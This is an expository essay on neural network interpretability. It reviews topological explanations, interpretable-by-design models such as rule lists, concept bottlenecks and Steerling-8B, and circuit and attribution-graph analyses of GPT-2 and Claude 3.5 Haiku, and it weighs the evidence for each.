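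Corneanu and colleagues' result could be useful to someone with no spare test data, but the evidence is a correlation. It also doesn't concern the wiring, because they connect two correlated nodes even if no path in the computation graph links them. In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) likewise found that changes in a network's topological summary from one stage of training to the next correlated with its accuracy on held-out data, but they did not establish that one depends on the other.

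Rabiza finds better evidence for T3 in work on graph neural networks, which take a graph as their input. CF-GNNExplainer, for instance, looks for the fewest edges to delete to change a prediction, then runs the model again to check. Such a test can show that a prediction about a person depended on a particular group of friends. However, these edges are part of the input data, and deleting them doesn't change the neural network's own wiring.

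Rabiza calls many of these accounts "candidate explanations", which are suggestive and help people interpret networks but don't yet meet T3. He thinks the missing experiments will be hard to run, because a topological property usually emerges from many details at once, and anyone who changes it will change other things too.

### Whether correlations can explain anything

Philosophers who think that explanations describe mechanisms have a more basic objection, which Craver made about models of the brain in his 2016 paper *The Explanatory Power of Network Models*. In some of these models, the nodes are convenient patches of tissue and the edges record which patches are active at the same time. As Kostić summarises the objection, these nodes need not be working parts of anything and the edges are only correlations, so the model can provide evidence about the brain but can't explain what it does.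 Similarly, a barometer can provide evidence that a storm is coming but can't explain the storm.

Kostić agrees that this is true of most such models but argues that some are exceptions. The likelihood of an epileptic seizure varies with how strongly activity across the brain is synchronised, and synchronisation can vary while the anatomical connections stay the same. He says that if seizures depend on synchronisation in this way, synchronisation explains them even though the patches of tissue were arbitrary.

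The reply shows that a network of correlations could explain something if the right dependence holds, but someone still has to establish that dependence in each case. Corneanu and colleagues' network is very similar to the brain models, with correlations for edges. They have shown that its shape predicts the gap in performance, but not that changing the shape would change the gap. Craver's objection therefore applies to their study as it stands.

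This objection has much less force against Olah's example, where the nodes are the working parts and the edges carry the values that pass between them. A mechanist may instead say that the wiring is just the organisation of a mechanism, so the explanation is still mechanistic. Kostić answers that if the organisation explains the outcome while everything else about the mechanism stays fixed, then topology explains it, which is what he set out to defend. Rabiza allows for mixed cases and concedes that the wiring and the causal structure coincide in so small a network. Still, Olah's proof works for any weights, so nobody has to find out what the hidden unit does, whereas researchers who look for circuits have to find out what the parts contribute.

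### Wiring that works with almost any weights

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Gaier and Ha tested how much a network's wiring can do on its own by searching for wirings that need no weight training. The search gave every connection in a candidate network the same weight, scored the network on a task with several values of that weight, and kept and modified the candidates that did well across all of them. Some of the resulting networks could control simple simulated bodies, and others classified MNIST digits well above chance.

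These networks are the most direct evidence that wiring can produce behaviour by itself, since no connection has a weight of its own. "Wiring" here has to include the function that each node computes, because the search chose those functions too. The search also selected the wiring for the task, so the experiment doesn't show that an architecture picked for other reasons would do anything useful. Training the individual weights improved the results further.

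A year later, Ramanujan and colleagues reported a result that sounds even stronger, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They took a large image network with random weights and left the weights unchanged. A training procedure gave each connection a score, adjusted the scores using labelled images and kept only the highest-scoring connections. The selected subnetwork matched the accuracy of a smaller standard network whose weights had been trained on ImageNet.

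The wiring alone does not explain this result, because selecting connections is a way of setting weights. Removing a connection has the same effect as changing its weight to zero, so the procedure chose between zero and a random value for every connection. Ten connections allow 1,024 selections, and a large network allows vastly more. The labelled images determined which selection was kept, so the selection holds what the network learned, much as trained weights would. The architecture fixed before training was the full network, which also contains selections that classify nothing correctly. The selected connections also suited their particular random values, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern to work with new random values unless the network is trained.

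A related experiment, in *Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks* (2020), separates the pattern of connections from their weights in networks from which an algorithm has removed most connections. The experimenters kept the surviving pattern, replaced the weights with new random ones, and compared the accuracy these networks could reach on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with that of randomly wired networks. Patterns from the "lottery ticket" method, which prunes a trained network, did about as well as random wiring, so their original advantage seems to have depended on their starting weights. But patterns from DNW and RigL, which rewire the network during training, beat random wiring, especially when few connections remained.

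## Architectures designed so that their parts can be read

In those last experiments, search algorithms and training procedures optimised the wiring for accuracy. Builders of interpretable-by-design models also want people to be able to read the result. The best-known argument for such models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It focuses on decisions about parole, bail and medical treatment, where a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone.

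She writes that explanations "must be wrong", where an explanation is a second, simpler model that copies most of what the first one does. If the copy matched the original on every input, it could replace the original, and the original would have been interpretable all along. So as long as people need both, the copy must be wrong on some inputs. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether the account they receive is one of the wrong ones.

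A copy can reproduce a model's outputs and still mislead people about how the model computes them. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a copy can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS computes them without it. Rudin would call such copies "summaries of predictions". In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, they may have behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness.

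Her argument works well against copies of a whole model but less well against explanations of a single output. In the message-sorting tree, "short, from a known author" guarantees the prediction "reads". This reason is simpler than the tree and is never wrong, because it applies only to short messages from known authors. Rudin also objects that many explanations of single outputs leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, shades the parts of an image that most affect an output. She shows two maps of the same photograph, one for why it might contain a husky and another for why it might contain a flute, and they look nearly the same.

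### The supposed cost in accuracy

Deep networks and much simpler models often do about equally well on tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. People usually accept an unreadable model because they expect it to be more accurate, but Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the results, correcting the data and trying again.

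Her best-known example is a model for predicting arrest within two years, which fits in a few lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

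share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar error rates, though COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Those inputs are a source of error in themselves. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

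Comparing the rule list with COMPAS does not test it against a complicated learned model, because by Rudin's account experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would be readable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from the studies she cites in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO also ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

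She also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models. A finite set of data rarely singles out one best model, so many models may be almost equally accurate. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and argues that a large one probably contains a simple model. Her argument depends heavily on that probability, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. She concedes that finding the simple one can take a lot of computing and expert effort. She doesn't recommend short rule lists for photographs, where a single pixel has no useful meaning. Designers have to decide what a readable part would be and build it into the network.

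### One function per feature

An additive model gives each input feature its own function and adds up the results:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

An additive model adds a constant b to the outputs of several functions, and training sets the constant and the shape of each function. Each function has only one input, so anyone can plot it as a curve, and the curves and the constant are the entire model. A doctor looking at such a model of pneumonia deaths could find the term that lowers the predicted risk for asthmatics and delete it.

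Network A from the first section would be additive without its final ReLU, with f₁ = ReLU(x1), f₂ = −ReLU(x2) and b = −1. The final ReLU makes the effect of x1 depend on x2. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when x2 is 0 but nothing when x2 is 5, so no single curve can show x1's effect on the output.

Rudin presents an additive model for released prisoners in which every function gives a whole number of points. Being 18 to 24 years old and having at least two prior arrests each add a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. If one of the arrests had been for a local ordinance, the score would be 3 and the risk 88.1%. A judge can check this by hand and can see that the model doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime.

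The restriction is a problem when features matter in combination, for example when two drugs are harmful only together. Designers can add functions of two features, which can still be plotted as heat maps, but each one gives the reader more to study. The form is nearly useless for images, because a bird can appear anywhere in the picture, so no pixel has a fixed role.

### A layout for each question

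Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues proposed a design for questions about images in *Neural Module Networks* (2016). Their system has no single computation graph. It assembles a new one for each question from a stock of small networks called modules. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, turns "Is there a red shape above a circle?" into this layout:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

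The layout is evaluated from the inside out. The module attend[circle] produces a map of where the circles are, and re-attend[above] moves the highlighted area upwards. A second map marks the red regions, combine[and] keeps the overlap between the two maps, and measure[is] turns it into a yes or no. A question about the colour of a tie needs only classify[colour](attend[tie]).

The layout shows the order of the steps and which results each step uses. But each module is a small neural network, and training rewarded only correct final answers. Nothing in training directly required attend[circle] to find circles, so the module names reflect only the designers' intentions. The original system also combined the modules' answer with a guess from another network that saw only the question, so the layout covered only part of the computation.

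### Patches of training images

Experts who explain how they recognised a bird tend to point at parts of it. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that works in a similar way. Its last layers contain prototypes, which are patches of training images that the network selects during training, such as the head of a particular sparrow. For a new photograph, the network measures how closely some part of it resembles each prototype, and computes

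score for a class = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

where each s is the similarity to one prototype and each w is a learned weight. Suppose the head prototype has weight 2 and similarity 0.9, and the throat prototype has weight 1 and similarity 0.6. They add 1.8 and 0.6 to the sparrow's score. These are terms in the network's actual calculation, so Rudin's objection to copies doesn't apply to them.

She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. The picture of a prototype doesn't show why two patches count as similar, because ordinary layers compute the similarity. A person who sees two sparrow heads side by side may assume that the network matched the beak, when it could have matched the colour or something about the lighting.

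### Concepts between the input and the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced another design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A first network, φ, turns the input x into values for a list of concepts that people have named. A second function, ψ, computes the answer from those values alone:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

One of their tasks was grading arthritis from X-rays of knees. The following example uses invented numbers and only three concepts, and its second step is a weighted sum:

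grade = 0.2 + 1.6 × narrowing + 1.2 × spurs + 0.8 × hardening

| Part of the sum | Value from φ | Adds to the grade | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Bone spurs | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Hardened bone | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Grade | – | 2.68 | 1.72 |

A radiologist who reads the middle column sees that the network has detected bone spurs. She looks at the X-ray, decides that the spur is a shadow, and changes 0.8 to 0. The second step runs again, without any retraining, and the grade falls from 2.68 to 1.72 (from 3 to 2 when rounded). With an ordinary network, she could reject the grade but would have no bone-spur value to correct.

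The design needs two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

Suppose experts gave this knee a grade of 2 and recorded narrowing but neither of the other signs, so the correct concept values are 1, 0 and 0. A network that produced concept values of 0, 1 and 0.75 would predict a grade of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. The error in the grade would be zero although all three concepts were wrong. The second loss, which sums the squared errors of the concepts, would be 1 + 1 + 0.5625, or about 2.56.

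The second loss requires someone to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. The list of concepts can also omit something the answer depends on. The network then either loses accuracy or, as researchers have found, may encode the missing information in the values of the listed concepts.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The largest current model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in full, and the performance figures below are Guide Labs' own. Steerling generates text by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64.

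No existing list of concepts was broad enough for general text, so the company made one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words and phrases. Other programs merged the roughly 500 million tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with those concepts. In a small test, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words that were unusually common in text labelled with it. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for names of closely related concepts. The test is good evidence that the names suit the text, but it didn't cover what Steerling computes.

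The concept module sits at the very end of the network, between the last transformer layer and the output head. In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. The output head multiplies h by a list of weights W for each possible token and adds up the products, which gives that token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = named + unnamed + remainder

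To compute the named part, a small network gives each concept in the library an activation between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies each concept's learned list of numbers by its activation and adds up the results. The unnamed part works the same way, using about 100,000 more concepts learned without labels, which capture information that the library doesn't cover. The remainder is what is left of h after subtracting these two parts.

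An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows why the split is exact. If h is (3, 1) and the weights for a token are (2, 1), the token's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

| Part | Numbers | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Named | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Unnamed | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Remainder | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Total, h | (3, 1) | 7 |

The output head only multiplies and adds, so the contributions of the parts always sum to the score. The named part's contribution splits in the same way into one contribution per concept.

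This exactness is easy to achieve, however, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. The sum would be just as exact if someone had picked the concepts' numbers at random. The split is meaningful only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. One loss rewards activating a named concept somewhere in a passage that has its label. Two others train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, without repeating what the named ones already represent. The module also discards the remainder at random times during training, so the model learns not to depend on it.

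### What the concept module costs

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. In a model with 10 million parameters, the same library would make up about 89%. Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

To measure how much the module reduces performance, they trained two types of language model with and without it, each at four levels of computing power. At every level they tried several model sizes to find the best one. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier described the reduction as a "fixed tax", and the results are broadly consistent with that. According to the fitted trends, ten times more computing power lowers the loss of a standard left-to-right model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the masked type, the figures are about 11% and 15%.

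Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper improvement to the library worsening the smallest models' performance, which leaves them more room to improve. It doesn't mean that concepts make large models better. Extending the trend for masked models with the module to the amount of computing used to train Steerling gives a loss of about 2.25, well below the actual 2.72. A different formula, which includes a minimum loss, came closer with a prediction of 2.61. Still, the sweeps are the best evidence of how much the module reduces performance, because each pair of models shared a design and training data, though all of these models were much smaller than Steerling.

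The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Guide Labs reports that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks, before instruction training |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
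| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so the claim is about right. But two weak older models lower that average, and Steerling is nearly 16 points behind OLMo 2. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for the five models in that comparison. The models differ in both data and computing, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap the concept module caused.

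A much smaller experiment suggests that the loss in performance depends on how strictly a design enforces its structure. In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a penalty when its attention fell outside blocks of related words. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different words. A uniform penalty in every layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 22.4%. Concentrating the penalty in the last layers raised it by only 4.0%. But this version also lost most of the structure, scoring 0.19 for keeping attention within the blocks, compared with 0.51 under the uniform penalty and 0.12 with no penalty.

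Steerling's remainder involves a similar compromise. The 2025 design had none, so every prediction had to pass through a concept. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without a remainder, and kept the remainder because the version without it lost so much capability. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

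### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of the contribution to Steerling's scores comes from the concept module. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so the share that passes through named concepts must be lower, and the figure doesn't reveal by how much. It also ignores plus and minus signs. Two invented cases show how much this can hide:

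| Named | Unnamed | Remainder | Token's score | Reported share for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 90% |

In the first case, named concepts supply less than a quarter of the score. In the second, the named and unnamed parts nearly cancel, and the remainder supplies half of the final score although its official share is 10%.

People may be able to name some of the unnamed concepts after training by looking at the tokens they promote. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* gives coherence scores of around 0.20 to 0.30 for the unnamed concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones, though the two groups overlap a lot. But a name assigned after training is a hypothesis about a finished network, and this kind of design is supposed to avoid the need for such hypotheses.

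The exact arithmetic also covers only the last step. It can show that a medical concept added 1.4 to a token's score, but not why that concept was active. An ordinary transformer computes h, and the small networks that extract the concepts from h also have learned weights. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the model lets people reliably answer certain questions about an output, not that the whole model is understandable. To trace a concept back to words in the prompt, Ismail and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that also works on ordinary networks.

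A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that the model could look interpretable while its named concepts have no effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where lowering a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount if the remainder stays fixed. But without edits, the three parts add up to h again, so the output head gives every token the same score as it would if the concept module were removed from the finished model. The earlier layers may have determined the next word before the module labels any concepts, and checking this means studying a trained transformer that wasn't designed to be read.

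## Circuits and attribution graphs found in trained networks

The lower layers of Steerling, like nearly every network in use, were not designed to be interpretable. Circuit researchers think such networks can still be explained. They hold that training produces subgraphs that carry out recognisable algorithms, and that finding the subgraph behind a behaviour and working out what its parts do explains the behaviour.

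In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They concluded that most neurons, or certain combinations of them, respond to something a person can describe. They call each such neuron or combination a feature, and they call a set of features with the weights that connect them a circuit. They also suspected that similar circuits form in different networks, but their evidence for this was anecdotal.

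Some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Such a neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a five-by-five grid of weights. When the simpler detector has the same orientation as the neuron, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. The neuron's value therefore rises when short pieces of curve at the right angle line up along a longer curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights and lower the value. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the learned ones. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

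A circuit can also reveal how a network recognises an object, which its outputs don't show. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and heads facing right, which suppress each other and join only at the end. It doesn't just detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Circuits are post-hoc explanations, but they are also structural, because they cite nodes and weights that the network contains. An explanation can be both, since "post-hoc" describes how someone arrived at it and "structural" describes what it is about. A circuit can be as wrong as any other post-hoc explanation, but people can test it by changing the weights and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

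### Swapping values between two runs

The language model GPT-2 small favours "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit responsible. They focused on the model's 144 attention heads, the units that copy information from earlier words to later ones. A head is said to "attend to" the words it takes the most information from.

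The search starts with a behaviour and a way to measure it. Wang and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. But the correct name had an average probability of only 49%, so outscoring the other name doesn't mean the model will output it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7%, perhaps because it uses a stricter measure. The circuit explains why the model scores "Mary" above "John", which is only part of why it outputs "Mary".

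The search also needs contrasting inputs. For these, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence patterns with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. They then ran the model on an original prompt, replacing one component's value with its value on a contrasting prompt. If the score difference changes a lot, the component matters.

Network A illustrates this and shows how much the result depends on the contrasting input. On the input (3, 1) its output is 1. With (3, −2) as the contrast, replacing the value of ReLU(x2) with 0 raises the output to 2, so that node matters. Replacing the value of ReLU(x1) doesn't change the output, because the value is 3 in both runs. The x1 branch supplies the 3 from which the network subtracts everything else, but this contrast can't reveal that. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' contrasting prompts have the same grammar as the originals, so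 the circuit they found leaves out whatever makes the model expect a name at all.

To find the edges that matter, the researchers used a more selective version of patching called path patching, which changes a head's value only along its direct paths to a chosen target. They first targeted the output and found three late heads that strongly raised the score difference and two that lowered it. They then targeted the three heads that raised it, found the heads that influenced them, and continued backwards through the network.

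The last step is to assign each head a role and test it. The three late heads seemed to copy names, since an average of 59% of their attention went to "Mary". To check, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

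| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
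| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

Together, they implement an algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. This description is far shorter than a trace of the whole network and covers every sentence of this type. Few people would have guessed that the signal marking "John" as a duplicate mostly encodes the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

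If the algorithm is right, the model should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, and the wrong name scored higher than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

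Removing all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, much less than expected, because eight other heads did the copying instead. Anyone who judged the name movers by this test alone would conclude that they hardly matter. The chip experiment has the same weakness, since jamming a transistor may do nothing because another part can do its job.

The circuit also depends on parts that Wang and colleagues did not explain. GPT-2's attention layers alternate with MLP layers, whose neurons process each word position separately. Removing every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about the names moves through the network, but not all of the processing it undergoes.

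### More concepts than neurons

Attention heads are large components that often do several unrelated jobs. Single neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found nothing that all three have in common. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

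Olah and colleagues think this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons. They call this superposition. Here is an invented example, in which two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect dogs by multiplying the two neurons' values by 1 and 0, the numbers that represent a dog, then adding the products and applying a ReLU. It outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for a car or a boat. Detectors for cars and boats work the same way. The scheme fails only when concepts occur together. If an image contains a dog and a car, the two neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and both detectors output about 0.5 instead of 1.

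Neither neuron here stands for a single concept, although the network represents all three. This happens in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads that information over neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network that rewrites the neurons' values as a combination of features. There are many more features than there are neurons, but only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this for the values at one point in the network. A transcoder instead imitates an MLP layer, predicting its output from its input with sparse features as the intermediate step.

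### A readable substitute for the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses attribution graphs to describe how a language model produces its next token. These graphs are based on transcoders. The paper covers a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that MLP layer and every later one:

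feature activations at a layer = JumpReLU(W × state at that layer)

predicted MLP output at a layer = sum of the contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones

Here W is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

error in the predicted MLP outputs + λ × penalty for active features

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

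Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so it was harder than ordinary text.

Agreement on half the prompts isn't enough to explain any particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head takes information from the same words, in the same proportions, as in the original run. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, although this match is guaranteed by construction, as with Steerling's remainder.

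With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight from the source to the target

Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its value before the threshold. With invented numbers, the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
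| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | – | – | 3.5 |

The error node's 0.3 is a part of the answer that nobody can interpret or trace further back.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths, keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, then drops the weaker edges. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

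### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both two-step reasoning and a memorised link between the two cities in the attribution graph. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The memorised link appears as direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

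They tested the graph by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, but "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

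The researchers put the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas, and Haiku then gave the capital of California. This result is the strongest evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have produced that answer on its own.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

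Frozen attention causes some of the failures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model copied that word. In simpler models, researchers know that an induction head matches the second "Aunt" to the first. The same gap would be serious for the sentence about Mary and John, because most of Wang and colleagues' explanation concerns why the name movers attend to one name and not the other.

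Error nodes stand for computation that an attribution graph's features don't capture, so they can hide where a behaviour comes from. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Attribution graphs also show only active features by default. An output sometimes depends on a feature having been switched off, and researchers have to suspect such a feature before they can add it to the graph.

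### Whether the original works the same way

Even a clear attribution graph describes the replacement model rather than the original model that people want to understand. Rudin's objection to explaining a model with a copy applies here, although the transcoder is a better copy than the ones she had in mind. It imitates the output of every MLP layer, whereas ProPublica's model of COMPAS imitated only the final scores. Still, Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could reproduce every layer's outputs perfectly on its training data but compute them differently.

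On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of the model with a separate transcoder for each layer shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version skips these repeated steps, which makes its graph easier to read. If the original model goes through these steps, as seems likely, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works.

Testing whether the graphs match the original model requires experiments on that model. Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, then compared these estimates with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model that the graphs describe. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a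 cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single edge in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

The tests in the case studies are also less demanding than they may seem. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Their technique guarantees that some effects within that range agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

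Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 has one set of paths that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should make Haiku add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the two calculations are separate, but it doesn't confirm a precise account of either.

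### Networks with few connections

One way to avoid a substitute is to train a network whose own neurons and weights are easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. These models are interpretable by design, but Gao and colleagues still had to look for circuits because, unlike the builders of concept bottlenecks, they didn't assign a role to any part of the network.

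The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task well while every other node was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

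Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both, but two in twenty tokens average 0.1, so it closes only one. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that ordinary models may use a similar method, though different methods can produce the same mistake.

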